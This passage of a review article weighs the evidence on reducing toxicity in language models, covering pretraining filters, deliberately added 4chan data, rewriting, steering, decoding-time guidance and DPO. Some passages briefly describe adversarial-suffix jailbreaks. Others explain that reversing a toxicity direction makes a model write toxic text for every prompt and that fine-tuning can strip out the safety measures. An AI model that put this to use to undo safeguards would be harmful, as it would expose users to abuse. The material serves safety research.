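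Each row comes from a single pretraining run, so small differences call for caution. Longpre and colleagues report unfiltered C4 twice, once for each set of filters they tested. The two AUCs differ by 0.019 on one dataset, although their averages across the four datasets are within about 0.001 of each other.

The same filters worked less well on the Pile, where removing 40% of the data reduced toxicity probability on toxic prompts only from 0.89 to 0.79. This may be because documents in the Pile are on average 2.4 times as long as those in C4, and a single score for a long document can miss a short abusive passage.

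Toxicity filtering also hurt question answering on topics unrelated to toxicity, by an average of 2.7% at the strictest cut-off on C4. Longpre and colleagues suggest that the smaller amount of data may explain this. However, one of their quality filters, which keep documents that resemble Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites, removed 54% of C4 and still improved question answering by 0.7%. That makes their explanation less convincing, and the kind of text a filter removes seems to matter more than the amount.

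Quality filters also had an unwelcome side effect, raising toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts from 0.42 to between 0.44 and 0.46. This may be partly because highly toxic documents in these corpora tended to score higher for quality than less toxic ones. Books, for example, were well written but were also the most toxic part of the Pile, with a lot of swearing and sex. That can't be the whole explanation, because removing the *highest*-quality documents also raised toxicity probability, to 0.44. A developer who applies both quality and toxicity filters may partly undo the effect of one with the other.

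Longpre and colleagues concluded that during pretraining, developers should prioritize the model's ability to recognize toxic text, since other methods can reduce toxic output later. They did not test whether a model pretrained on more toxic text ends up less toxic after those methods are applied.

### Adding toxic text on purpose

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* supplies that test. Its argument starts with how a network stores concepts. Inside a transformer, many concepts correspond roughly to directions among the activations, the vectors that pass between layers. A model has more concepts to store than dimensions to store them in, so some of the directions have to overlap. If *v*<sub>i</sub> is a vector of length 1 in the direction of concept *i*, its entanglement is

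$$E_i=\max_{j\ne i}\,|v_i\cdot v_j|$$

An entanglement of 0 means the direction is perpendicular to all the others, and 1 means it coincides with another or points the opposite way. Suppose the directions for toxicity and illness have a dot product of 0.8. Pushing the activations one unit away from toxicity also pushes them 0.8 units away from illness, so a model that avoids insults may struggle to discuss cancer. With a dot product of 0.2, the shift away from illness would be a quarter as large.

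The researchers first tried this on tiny transformers that had to store 12 patterns in 4 dimensions. Some overlap was unavoidable. With *N* directions in *M* dimensions, at least one pair must have an entanglement of

$$\sqrt{\frac{N-M}{(N-1)M}}=\sqrt{\frac{12-4}{11\times 4}}\approx 0.43$$

or more. Patterns that were rare in the training data ended up more entangled than the rest, and the difference shrank as the researchers added examples. They reasoned that toxicity is one of the rare patterns in a filtered corpus, so a model trained on it stores toxicity in a tangle with unrelated concepts.

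They then trained 1-billion-parameter Olmo models on C4 mixed with posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse. They kept the amount of C4 constant, varied the 4chan share from 0% to 25%, and ran the training twice for each mixture.

The researchers tested how clearly the models represented toxicity by training probes, which are simple linear classifiers that take a model's activations as input. They trained one probe on each of a model's 384 attention heads (the parallel units that carry out attention), using texts from ToxiGen. Average accuracy was only about 0.9 percentage points higher in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the one trained with none (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). The number of highly accurate heads grew more noticeably, which matters because the next step used only the 30 most accurate heads.

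That step was activation steering, which changes a model's activations while it writes. In simplified form, the software replaces the output *h* of each chosen head with

$$h'=h-\alpha v$$

where *v* is the direction of toxicity and α sets the strength. Perspective API then scored the continuations, here on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column gives the loss on ordinary web text, which shows how much each treatment damaged the model.

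| 4chan share | Steering | Toxicity, ToxiGen prompts | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 0% | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 0% | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| 0% | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

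Without steering, toxicity rose as the 4chan share of the training data grew from 0% to 20%. With steering, toxicity fell until the share reached 10%, then rose again but stayed below the level of the steered model trained without 4chan text.

The advantage looks smaller when models with similar losses are compared. Medium steering of the 10% model and strong steering of the 0% model resulted in similar losses (2.85 and 2.88). The 10% model was much less toxic on ToxiGen prompts (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). The researchers had trained their probes on ToxiGen, which may be why steering helped more there.

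The benefit of including 4chan data was clearer after preference tuning, which lowered the 0% model's score on RealToxicityPrompts only to 29.7 but the 10% model's to 13.0, with almost the same loss (2.71 and 2.73). On ToxiGen, the scores were 38.9 and 27.5. Ordinary instruction tuning also left the 10% model with lower scores, but by less than 3 points on either test. However, the preference data was general-purpose and hardly improved the 0% model. Preference data aimed at toxicity might improve that model much more and narrow the gap.

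### How far the argument for toxic data extends

All this evidence comes from models of one size, trained on at most 26 billion tokens, with one source of toxic text. Posts on 4chan use distinctive slang and cover distinctive subjects, so the models may have learned partly to tell 4chan from C4 rather than toxic text from harmless text. The gains on ToxiGen, whose statements look nothing like forum posts, are evidence against this explanation but don't rule it out.

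The experiment also differs from the choice most developers face. The researchers added concentrated abuse to C4, which had already been filtered. A developer usually starts with raw web text, where toxicity is spread across novels, news comments and pornography, and decides what to delete. Keeping mildly offensive pages that make up 4% of the training data may have little of the effect that adding 4chan text did when it made up 10%.

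Steering has the further weakness that someone has to apply it every time. Suppose a share *s* of a model's users run it with weak steering and the rest without. On RealToxicityPrompts, the 10% model is less toxic on average only if

$$20.1s+46.1(1-s)<24.8s+31.2(1-s)$$

which requires *s* to be above about 76%. On ToxiGen prompts the threshold is about 29%. A company that runs its own chatbot can easily meet either condition. A company that releases its model's parameters can't, because anyone who downloads them can leave the steering out. Preference tuning avoids this problem at first, since it changes the parameters themselves, but users can reverse much of it with further fine-tuning.

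The researchers also attacked the models with nonsensical suffixes optimised to produce harmful answers. With strong steering, the attack succeeded on 38.5% of 200 prompts for the 10% model and 46% for the clean one. This difference of 15 prompts could be due to chance.

A similar pattern has appeared in larger models, though not with toxic language. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of writing about AI systems, then asked them to choose between good and bad conduct for an AI. The unfiltered model chose badly on 45% of the questions. Filtering out most discussion of AI lowered this to 31%, while adding invented stories of well-behaved AI systems lowered it to 9%. Adding stories of badly behaved systems raised it to 51%. But after all the models had the same alignment training, the model trained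 on stories of bad behavior chose badly less often than the unfiltered model.

Tice and colleagues suggest that the 4chan result may explain this reversal. If so, the effect isn't limited to small models or to one forum. But the model trained on the good stories still performed best after alignment, so their results give developers more reason to add good examples than to keep bad ones.

### Rewriting toxic documents

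Some researchers have looked for ways to keep the information in toxic documents without teaching a model to imitate them. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) proposes rewriting harmful documents to explain the danger, adding examples of refusals, and tagging unsafe text so that a model can distinguish it from other text.

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, rewrote a collection of hate speech using a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Whenever a smaller model trained on the hate speech strongly favoured a token, the software made the larger model less likely to use it. The software then chose among several rewrites based on both low toxicity and closeness to the original meaning.

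They fine-tuned existing models on the rewritten texts. In GPT-2 XL, toxicity probability fell from 0.54 to 0.18 on the kinds of hate those texts covered, and from 0.40 to 0.19 on hate towards disabled people, which the texts had left out. Rewrites made with a prompt alone lowered the 0.54 only to 0.48, so most of the reduction came from the warning system. The models' writing also became duller and less fluent. The number of different word pairs in the output, relative to its length, fell by about half. For Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, the perplexity of the output rose from 7.5 to 18.4.

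Shao and colleagues present their rewriting method as a way to clean pretraining data, but they tested it only by fine-tuning models already pretrained on ordinary web text. They also didn't compare rewriting documents with deleting them. Their results show that fine-tuning on rewritten text can detoxify an existing model, but not whether a model pretrained on rewritten text would be safer than one pretrained on filtered data.

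### Penalising influential tokens

Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *IF-GUIDE*, kept the toxic documents and trained their models against parts of them. The method relies on influence functions, which estimate how learning a piece of training text changes what a model writes. For token *j* of document *i*, the score is

$$S_{ij}=(g_{\text{tox}}-g_{\text{safe}})^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla\log p(x_{ij}\mid x_{i,<j})$$

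Here *g*<sub>tox</sub> is the average change in the parameters that would make a set of known toxic texts more likely, and *g*<sub>safe</sub> is the same for harmless texts. The gradient on the right is the change that would make the token more likely, and *H* adjusts for how sensitive the loss is to each parameter. A high score means learning the token would push the model towards toxic text and away from harmless text. Subtracting *g*<sub>safe</sub> keeps common words such as "the" from scoring highly.

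Coalson and colleagues selected up to 2% of the tokens, including the immediate neighbours of high scorers. Their training loss rewards a model for predicting ordinary tokens and penalises it for predicting the selected set *T*:

$$L=-\sum_{j\notin T}\log p(x_{ij}\mid x_{i,<j})+\sum_{j\in T}\log p(x_{ij}\mid x_{i,<j})$$

They pretrained small models on a billion tokens of OpenWebText, repeated four times, and compared this approach with toxicity filtering. For filtering, they replaced every deleted document with clean text, so all the models trained on the same amount of text. An open-source classifier scored toxicity on prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. In the table, TP is toxicity probability and PPL is perplexity on non-toxic web text.

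| Model | Untreated, TP | PPL | Filtered, TP | PPL | IF-Guide, TP | PPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160 million | 0.560 | 25.8 | 0.304 | 25.6 | 0.054 | 26.8 |
| Pythia, 410 million | 0.575 | 20.8 | 0.334 | 20.6 | 0.085 | 21.9 |
| Pythia, 1 billion | 0.591 | 18.7 | 0.357 | 18.6 | 0.065 | 22.2 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.593 | 17.8 | 0.350 | 17.7 | 0.085 | 23.0 |

Filtering lowered toxicity by about 40% without making the model worse at predicting ordinary text. The damage in Welbl and colleagues' experiment may therefore have come from discarding so much harmless text along with the toxic text.

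IF-Guide lowered toxicity much further, but it also raised perplexity, especially in larger models. The increase was 4% in the smallest Pythia and 19% in the largest. After treatment, the largest model predicted web text slightly worse than the one with 410 million parameters. Coalson and colleagues attribute the increase to the small amount of training data and expect it to be smaller in real pretraining runs, but they haven't tested this. When they used the method only to fine-tune existing models, including a Pythia with 2.8 billion parameters, perplexity rose by at most 0.5%.

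One of their tests suggests that their models do encode toxic representations, although they also write that the models do not. When they pushed the activations of the treated 1-billion-parameter Pythia against its own toxicity direction, toxicity probability rose to 1.0, meaning every prompt produced toxic text. The model had evidently learned a direction that separates toxic from harmless text and used it to suppress toxic text. This fits the argument that a model needs toxic examples to learn to avoid toxic text. Someone with access to the parameters could also turn this suppression off.

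### When safety data enters pretraining

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They added rewritten harmful documents and examples of refusals at the beginning, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never. Until then, the models trained only on safe text. Some versions also included tags marking harmful text.

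With ordinary sampling, the base model trained only on safe text was the most likely to comply with harmful requests. The safest base models first received the safety data 20% or 60% of the way through training. The software could also use the tags to steer the output, by discarding the half of the candidate continuations that the model predicted were most likely to be followed by a tag. With this method, introducing the safety data at the start of training worked best, probably because the model had more time to learn what the tag meant.

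This is evidence against relying on filtering alone, but it doesn't support keeping toxic text as it is, because none of the models were trained on untreated harmful text. The safe-only model may have done poorly because it wasn't trained on the refusals, rather than because of what it knew about harm. The models that started later were also trained on less safety data overall. The tests measured compliance with harmful requests, not toxicity.

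### The result that would decide the dispute

A decisive experiment would pretrain models of perhaps 1, 7 and 30 billion parameters on each of four versions of ordinary web text. The versions would be unfiltered, filtered, rewritten, and filtered with a measured amount of toxic text put back, all with the same number of tokens. Researchers would then give all the models the same alignment training, with preference data that covers toxicity, and compare them at similar losses on harmless text, including text about minority groups. They would test the models again after fine-tuning them on a harmless subject such as mathematics, to see how much of the alignment survives.

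If keeping toxic text helps, models trained on it should be less toxic after alignment than those trained on filtered data, at every size and according to both human raters and classifiers. Filtering is the better choice if alignment lowers toxicity to the same level in all the versions and the filtered models stay less toxic when alignment weakens. The answer could also depend on who runs the model, since toxic data might help a company that controls every use of its chatbot but be a mistake in a model that anyone can download and modify.

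The experiment should also separate the share of toxic text from its amount. The best mixture with 4chan included roughly 2 billion tokens of 4chan text. If a model needs a certain amount of toxic text to represent toxicity clearly, a corpus of 10 trillion tokens would supply that amount even if only 0.02% were toxic, and a large model could learn enough from the toxic text that a filter misses. If the share matters instead, the same corpus would need about a trillion toxic tokens. Training models on increasing amounts of clean text while keeping the amount of toxic text fixed would show which matters.

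## Are larger models harder to detoxify?

Repeating pretraining is expensive, so most detoxification starts from a finished model. Developers can train it further, change how it selects tokens, edit its activations or train it on human preferences between answers. A larger model could be harder to detoxify because the same treatment removes less of its toxicity, or because the same reduction in toxicity reduces its fluency and ability more. Both problems occur when larger models are trained further. There is less evidence on the other methods, partly because researchers developed many of them on GPT-2 and seldom compared several sizes.

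### Further training on clean text

Wang, Ping and colleagues (2022) studied the widest range of model sizes in *Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models*. They detoxified five decoder-only models with 126 million to 530 billion parameters, all pretrained on the same English corpus. Before detoxification, the models were about equally toxic on RealToxicityPrompts, with 25 continuations per prompt, so Wang and colleagues concluded that toxicity comes from the training data, not model size. However, Pythia's toxicity rose with size when the prompts were much longer.

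The researchers then trained each model further on one of two collections of clean text. The first was the least toxic 2% of a web corpus, the approach Gehman and colleagues had tried on GPT-2. The second was text the model had generated, initially without a prompt. The researchers took the least toxic results, cut each in half and used the first halves as new prompts, which tend to produce harmless continuations. They scored about 100,000 of the resulting documents with Perspective API and kept the least toxic half for training. Each model went through its training set three times.

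| Parameters | Toxicity probability, untreated | After web text | After self-generated text | Perplexity, untreated and after self-generated text | Average accuracy on nine tasks, untreated and after self-generated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 126 million | 57% | 37% | 30% | 17.8, 19.6 | 46.7, 46.3 |
| 357 million | 58% | 43% | 36% | 13.2, 14.4 | 50.0, 49.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 59% | 43% | 37% | 10.2, 11.2 | 54.3, 54.4 |
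| 8.3 billion | 59% | 45% | 38% | 7.9, 8.9 | 60.0, 59.1 |
| 530 billion | 59% | 49% | 43% | 6.3, 7.9 | 64.6, 62.6 |

Self-generated text worked better at every model size, even with only a third as much of it. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model's own text covers what it is most likely to generate, so training on the clean part changes its output more efficiently.

With self-generated text, toxicity probability fell by 27 percentage points in the smallest model and by 16 in the largest. The largest model's perplexity also rose more, by 25% compared with 10% for the smallest. But effectiveness declines slowly with size. The reduction was 22 points at 357 million parameters and 21 points at 8.3 billion, a 23-fold increase in size.

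Each model trained on different self-generated text, so differences in the quality of that text could have caused the trend. That can't be the whole explanation, because the web text was the same for every model and its effect also shrank with size, from 20 points to 10. Larger models may also be better at learning a clean style while keeping an abusive one for toxic prompts. On those prompts, training on self-generated text lowered the smallest model's toxicity probability from 88% to 69%, but the largest model's only from 88% to 80%.

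Wang and colleagues tried two ways to detoxify the largest model further. Doubling the amount of self-generated text lowered toxicity probability from 43% to 41%, with little further damage to the model. Training on the original text five times instead of three lowered it to 39%, but accuracy fell to 58.8, below that of the untreated 8.3-billion-parameter model. Neither came close to the 30% that the smallest model reached with the ordinary treatment.

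Human ratings support these results. Crowdworkers rated the most toxic of 25 continuations for each of 300 prompts. Across 19 models and treatments, their average scores had a correlation of 0.97 with Perspective API's. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) reports tests of a different training method with data made from 3,000, 6,000 and 20,000 ToxiGen prompts. More data improved detoxification, and larger models gained the most from it.

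### Training only a small part of the model

Fine-tuning normally adjusts every parameter. Developers can instead train adapters, which are pairs of small layers added inside each transformer layer, and leave the original parameters unchanged. Wang and colleagues trained adapters until toxicity was about as low as after full fine-tuning, then compared how much each method had damaged the model.

Adapters made almost no difference at 8.3 billion parameters. At 530 billion, perplexity was 7.2 with adapters and 7.9 without them, accuracy was 63.3 compared with 62.6, and toxicity probability was 41% compared with 43%. Adapters therefore prevent some of the extra loss of quality from detoxifying a very large model, but the model is still much more toxic than a small one after the same kind of training.

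Prefix tuning, which trains a set of vectors placed before the text, was less useful. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, it lowered toxicity probability only to 48–50%, compared with 45% or 46% for adapters and 43% for full fine-tuning on the same web text.

### Subtracting a toxic model's preferences

Other methods leave the model unchanged and adjust the probabilities used to sample each token. In contrastive decoding, a second model, trained to write toxic text, shows which tokens to avoid. The version in *Parameter-Efficient Detoxification with Contrastive Decoding* (Niu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) needs only toxic examples for training, about 160,000 comments that most of Jigsaw's annotators had found toxic. The second model, called the detoxifier, is normally the same network as the first with 100 trained vectors placed before the text, so it needs hardly any extra memory.

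At each step, the software keeps only the tokens that the original model considers plausible, then computes

$$P=P_{\text{gen}}+\alpha\,(P_{\text{gen}}-P_{\text{det}})$$

where *P*<sub>gen</sub> is the original model's probability for a token, *P*<sub>det</sub> is the detoxifier's and α sets the strength. It replaces results below 0 with 0 and results above 1 with 1, then divides by the sum so that the probabilities add up to 1.

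Suppose, with invented numbers, that the text so far is "The new manager is" and three words can follow.

| Word | Original model | Detoxifier | Formula at α = 1 | New probability at α = 1 | Formula at α = 5 | New probability at α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| friendly | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 2.15 | 1 |
| strict | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.21 | −0.10 | 0 |
| stupid | 0.20 | 0.45 | −0.05 | 0 | −1.05 | 0 |

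The formula removes a word completely when

$$\frac{P_{\text{det}}}{P_{\text{gen}}}\ge\frac{1+\alpha}{\alpha}$$

At α = 1, a word disappears only if the detoxifier gives it at least twice the probability that the original model does. At α = 5, the setting Niu and colleagues chose, 1.2 times the probability is enough, so the harmless "strict" disappears along with "stupid".

The method still detoxified GPT-2 Large with little loss of fluency. On 10,000 non-toxic prompts, toxicity probability fell from 0.520 to 0.115, while perplexity rose only from 25.5 to 27.5. Niu and colleagues then paired models and detoxifiers of different sizes and tested them on 1,000 prompts. The table shows the toxicity probability for each pair.

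| Model | No detoxifier | Smallest detoxifier in the family | Detoxifier of the same size | Largest detoxifier in the family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.413 | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.195 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.413 | 0.195 | 0.149 | 0.201 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.400 | 0.215 | 0.115 | 0.175 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.432 | 0.230 | 0.124 | 0.124 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 0.285 | 0.104 | 0.104 | 0.155 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 0.275 | 0.143 | 0.112 | 0.164 |
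| Llama 2, 70 billion | 0.276 | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.157 |

Niu and colleagues concluded that detoxification becomes less effective as the difference in size between a model and its detoxifier grows. The results for GPT-2 XL fit this conclusion well, since toxicity probability rose from 0.124 to 0.177, 0.202 and 0.230 as the detoxifier shrank. The results for the largest Llama 2 model do not, because toxicity probability was the same with a detoxifier a tenth of the model's size as with one of equal size. Only expected maximum toxicity was lower with the larger detoxifier (0.277 against 0.295).

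A detoxifier that was too large also worked poorly, so the problem seems to be the mismatch in size. Niu and colleagues suggest that two models' probabilities are more compatible when the models have the same parameters. The 1.2 threshold makes this plausible, because models of different sizes often disagree by more than 20% about ordinary words, and the formula treats any such disagreement as a sign of toxicity. When GPT-2 XL served as the detoxifier for GPT-2 Small, perplexity rose from 49.9 to 91.0. The larger model is usually more confident about the word that fits best, so the formula probably removed many good words. When GPT-2 Small served as the detoxifier for GPT-2 XL, perplexity hardly changed (18.2 to 18.5), but more toxicity remained.

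In the same-size pairs, this method reduced toxicity less in larger Llama 2 models, but there was no trend with size in the GPT-2 family. The reduction was 71% for both the smallest and largest GPT-2 models. For Llama 2, it fell from 64% at 7 billion parameters to 59% at 13 billion and 43% at 70 billion, while perplexity rose by 17% to 19% at all three sizes. However, Niu and colleagues chose α using GPT-2 Large and the smallest Llama 2, and a setting chosen for the 70-billion-parameter model might have closed some of the gap.

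### The cost of running extra models

DExperts, an older method of the same kind, uses two extra models, an "expert" trained on harmless text and an "anti-expert" trained on toxic text:

$$P\propto P_{\text{base}}\left(\frac{P_{\text{expert}}}{P_{\text{anti}}}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Wang and colleagues tried it on their 1.3-billion-parameter model. Toxicity probability fell from 59% to 18%, far below the 37% they achieved with self-generated text. But perplexity nearly doubled, from 10.2 to 19.9, and accuracy fell from 54.3 to 46.2, slightly below that of the untreated 126-million-parameter model. Text generation also took three times as long. Filtering the output instead, with up to four attempts per continuation, lowered toxicity probability to 39% without affecting accuracy, but required four times the computation.

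A replication by Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, gave more favourable results for DExperts on GPT-2 Small. With one continuation per prompt, 4.2% of the model's texts were toxic without DExperts and none were toxic with it. The researchers also penalised repetition when using DExperts but apparently not in the untreated model, so the penalty may explain part of the difference.

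Surana and colleagues then gave the treated model prompts from ToxiGen, and 98.5% of its continuations scored as safe. They interpret the remaining 1.5% as a weakness against implicit hate, which is plausible because the anti-expert was trained mostly on explicit comments. But they did not run the untreated model on these prompts, so it is unclear how much DExperts helped. Perspective API also tends to miss politely worded abuse, so the true failure rate could be higher.

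In the same study, DExperts raised the average time per text from 0.2 to 2.0 seconds. Running three models of equal size should take about three times as long as running one, so much of the tenfold slowdown probably comes from the software. The average was 3.2 seconds on ToxiGen prompts. Surana and colleagues attribute this to the prompts' difficulty, but a simpler explanation is that they allowed 30 tokens there instead of 20, and DExperts does the same work for every token.

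The relative cost of guidance can fall as the main model grows if the guide stays small. In reward-augmented decoding, or RAD, a small reward model estimates how toxic the text will become if a given token comes next. The software adds this estimate to the main model's score for the token:

$$z(v\mid x)=z_{\text{LM}}(v\mid x)+\beta\,\hat r(v\mid x)$$

Here *z*<sub>LM</sub> is the main model's score for token *v* after text *x*, before conversion to a probability, *r̂* is the reward (higher for less toxic text), and β sets how strongly the reward counts. The original RAD processes every candidate token separately. Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens (2024) trained a faster version that scores all the candidates at once, in *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation*.

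If computation is proportional to parameters, a 1-billion-parameter guide adds about 150% to the computation of a 13-billion-parameter model when it scores 20 candidates separately, but about 8% when it scores them together. Troshin and colleagues used TinyLlama to guide Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and scoring candidates together achieved nearly the same balance of toxicity and fluency as scoring them separately. A reward model scores the text directly, so unlike a detoxifier, it doesn't need to match the main model's probabilities for ordinary words. This may make it a better choice for large models, although Troshin and colleagues did not compare guides of different sizes.

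Detoxification methods that need gradients from the main model become much less practical as the model grows. Wang and colleagues' largest model needed 16 data-centre chips to generate text but 280 to compute gradients. PPLM, an early detoxification method, computes gradients several times for each token.

### Steering with sparse autoencoders

Activation steering, which worked better after some toxic pretraining, requires a direction that represents toxicity. A sparse autoencoder can supply one. It is a separate network that learns to describe a model's activations as a combination of a few directions from a very long list:

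$$h=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}h+b_{\text{dec}}$$

The vector *x* holds the activations of one layer for one token, and *x̂* is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it. The function σ sets low values to zero, so most entries of *h* are zero. Each entry is called a feature, and the matching column of *W*<sub>dec</sub> is its direction. One feature may be active mainly on swear words and another on place names, though many are harder to interpret.

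In *Breaking Bad Tokens*, Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025) fed profane and derogatory words to GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B and noted which features were active on the most tokens. They discarded irrelevant features by hand, then tested two methods on the rest. Feature ablation sets a toxic feature to zero. Steering multiplies the feature's direction by its highest recorded activation and by a strength between 0.5 and 2.5, then subtracts the result from the activations. A strength of 1 cancels the feature at its most active, while 2.5 pushes the activations well past that point, even on tokens where the feature was inactive.

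The researchers used 1,199 especially provocative prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and scored the continuations for toxicity with Detoxify, an open-source classifier. They used GPT-4o-mini to judge the fluency of 250 continuations per treatment.

| Treatment | GPT-2 Small, toxicity | GPT-2 Small, fluency | Gemma 2 2B, toxicity | Gemma 2 2B, fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation | Falls by about 0.14 | Little change | Falls by 0.05 to 0.08 | Little change |
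| Steering every token, strength 2.5 | Close to 0 in the earlier layer tested | Nearly all text incoherent | Falls to about 0.11 | Little change |

GPT-2's near-zero toxicity score is weak evidence of successful detoxification, because its text was already mostly incoherent at a steering strength of 1.5. Steering only when a toxic feature was active preserved its fluency better but removed less toxicity. Gemma stayed fluent under almost all the treatments. At strengths of 1.5 and above, steering every token lowered toxicity more than any of the five methods Goyal and colleagues used for comparison, including preference tuning. However, they reported steering results for whichever single feature worked best, which overstates the method's effectiveness if they chose that feature using the test prompts.

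Gemma's better result suggests that larger models tolerate steering better, the opposite of the pattern for further training. But the two autoencoders also used different activation functions (σ), and Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of this difference from that of model size. Even without this problem, two models from different developers wouldn't be enough to establish a trend.

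Neither model lost much accuracy on seven standard benchmarks, even at the highest strength. The largest drop was about 6%, for GPT-2 on yes-or-no questions. Since GPT-2 could no longer write coherent sentences under the same treatment, these benchmarks are a poor test of whether a detoxified model is still usable.

Gemma's toxicity after steering was 0.062 higher on average with an autoencoder of about 65,000 features than with one of 16,000, because the larger autoencoder had split the toxic feature into several narrower ones. Subtracting these together reduced the difference to 0.01. Anyone who uses a wider autoencoder for a larger model may therefore have to find and combine more features.

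### How preference tuning lowers toxicity

Preference tuning is effective, so the more interesting question is what it changes. The most studied form, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains a model on pairs of answers, making the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely relative to the original model.

In one early explanation, Andrew Lee and colleagues (2024) proposed that DPO leaves a model's toxic features in place and teaches it to bypass them. The claim concerns the neurons in the part of each transformer layer that processes tokens one at a time. Each neuron *i* has an activation *m*<sub>i</sub>, which depends on the text, and a fixed vector *v*<sub>i</sub>, and together the neurons add

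$$\sum_i m_i v_i$$

to the token's representation. Some of the fixed vectors point in a direction associated with toxic text. On this account, DPO makes small changes in earlier layers so that these neurons become less active, while their vectors stay almost the same. The model keeps its ability to write toxic text but uses it less.

*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) tests how much of DPO's effect on toxicity comes from changes to toxic neurons. For each model, the researchers picked the 256 neurons whose vectors were closest to the toxic direction, then ran the original model with only those neurons set to their post-DPO activations. This reproduced between 2.5% and 24% of DPO's effect, depending on the model. It would have reproduced the full effect if DPO worked entirely through toxic neurons.

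The chosen neurons make up less than 0.05% of the total, so their effect is at least 50 times what one would expect from their number. Still, most of the reduction comes from changes elsewhere, so a developer can't expect to undo or copy DPO by adjusting a few hundred neurons. This corrects the explanation of how the bypass works, but it doesn't show that DPO erases anything. Surana and colleagues describe separate work on editing parameters directly, whose developers also concluded that ordinary fine-tuning and DPO may only suppress toxic parameters, which would help explain why jailbreaks and further fine-tuning can bring toxic text back.

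*Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) lists a drop in GPT-2 Large's toxicity probability from 0.254 to 0.026 with DPO. The text also became less varied, with the proportion of distinct word pairs falling from 0.87 to 0.76. The same list gives DExperts a score of 0.128, about five times the DPO score, but it apparently combines results from different scoring runs, since Niu and colleagues report that same 0.128 alongside an untreated score of 0.520.

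None of these studies shows that preference tuning works less well on larger models. In Jain and colleagues' tests, Llama 2-Chat produced hardly any toxic text at any of its three sizes, so a company can largely suppress toxic output even in a model with 70 billion parameters. Whether the largest model needed more preference data than the smaller ones is unknown.

### Methods built for GPT-2

It is hard to tell whether larger models are harder to detoxify, partly because many methods have been tested on only a few models. In *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) compared seven methods, including their own, on GPT-2 Large. They dropped four, including DExperts, from their tests on Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 2 because these methods relied on components made for GPT-2 and their developers had not implemented or evaluated them for the newer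 models. Of the other existing methods, only RAD and SASA, which steers token choice using the model's own internal representations, were easy to apply to the newer models.

The method that Saglam and Kalogerias propose, TIDE, changes the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens and nothing else. The software adds random noise to these vectors several times, has the model write a continuation each time, and scores the results with Perspective API. If Φ(*X*) is the toxicity score of the continuation for prompt vectors *X*, it estimates the direction in which toxicity rises as

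$$g=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\Phi(X+\mu U_i)-\Phi(X)}{\mu}\,U_i$$

where *U*<sub>i</sub> is random noise, μ is its size and *N* is 8 or 16. It then moves the vectors a short way in the opposite direction, repeating until the score falls below 0.5 or it has made 10 attempts.

The table shows the share of 1,199 provocative prompts for which a model produced at least one toxic text in three attempts. It also shows perplexity, calculated with a larger model from the same family. The RAD results use a medium strength (β = 75).

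| Model | Untreated, toxic | Perplexity | RAD, toxic | Perplexity | TIDE, toxic | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, 0.8 billion | 63.9% | 4.1 | 6.6% | 6.3 | 0.3% | 5.5 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 58.8% | 3.4 | 8.5% | 5.0 | 0.2% | 4.6 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 29.5% | 4.3 | 6.7% | 5.3 | 0.3% | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 61.7% | 3.5 | 9.8% | 5.2 | 6.0% | 5.2 |

TIDE has an unfair advantage here, because it stops when Perspective API's score drops below 0.5, and the evaluation then uses the same tool to count scores above 0.5. When Saglam and Kalogerias scored the texts with Detoxify instead, TIDE's lead over RAD at similar perplexity almost vanished for both Llama (an average maximum toxicity of 0.123 against 0.127) and GPT-2 (0.114 against 0.121). TIDE was also slower, taking 9 seconds per prompt for Llama against RAD's 1 second.

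Llama, the largest of the four, kept the most toxicity under both methods. But the models come from different families, and RAD's results don't otherwise worsen steadily with size. DExperts lowered GPT-2 Large's toxic share only from 63.9% to 56.2% in this test, a much weaker result than in the replication on GPT-2 Small. This test used more provocative prompts, and its software nearly always chose the most probable token, which limits the effect of methods that adjust probabilities.

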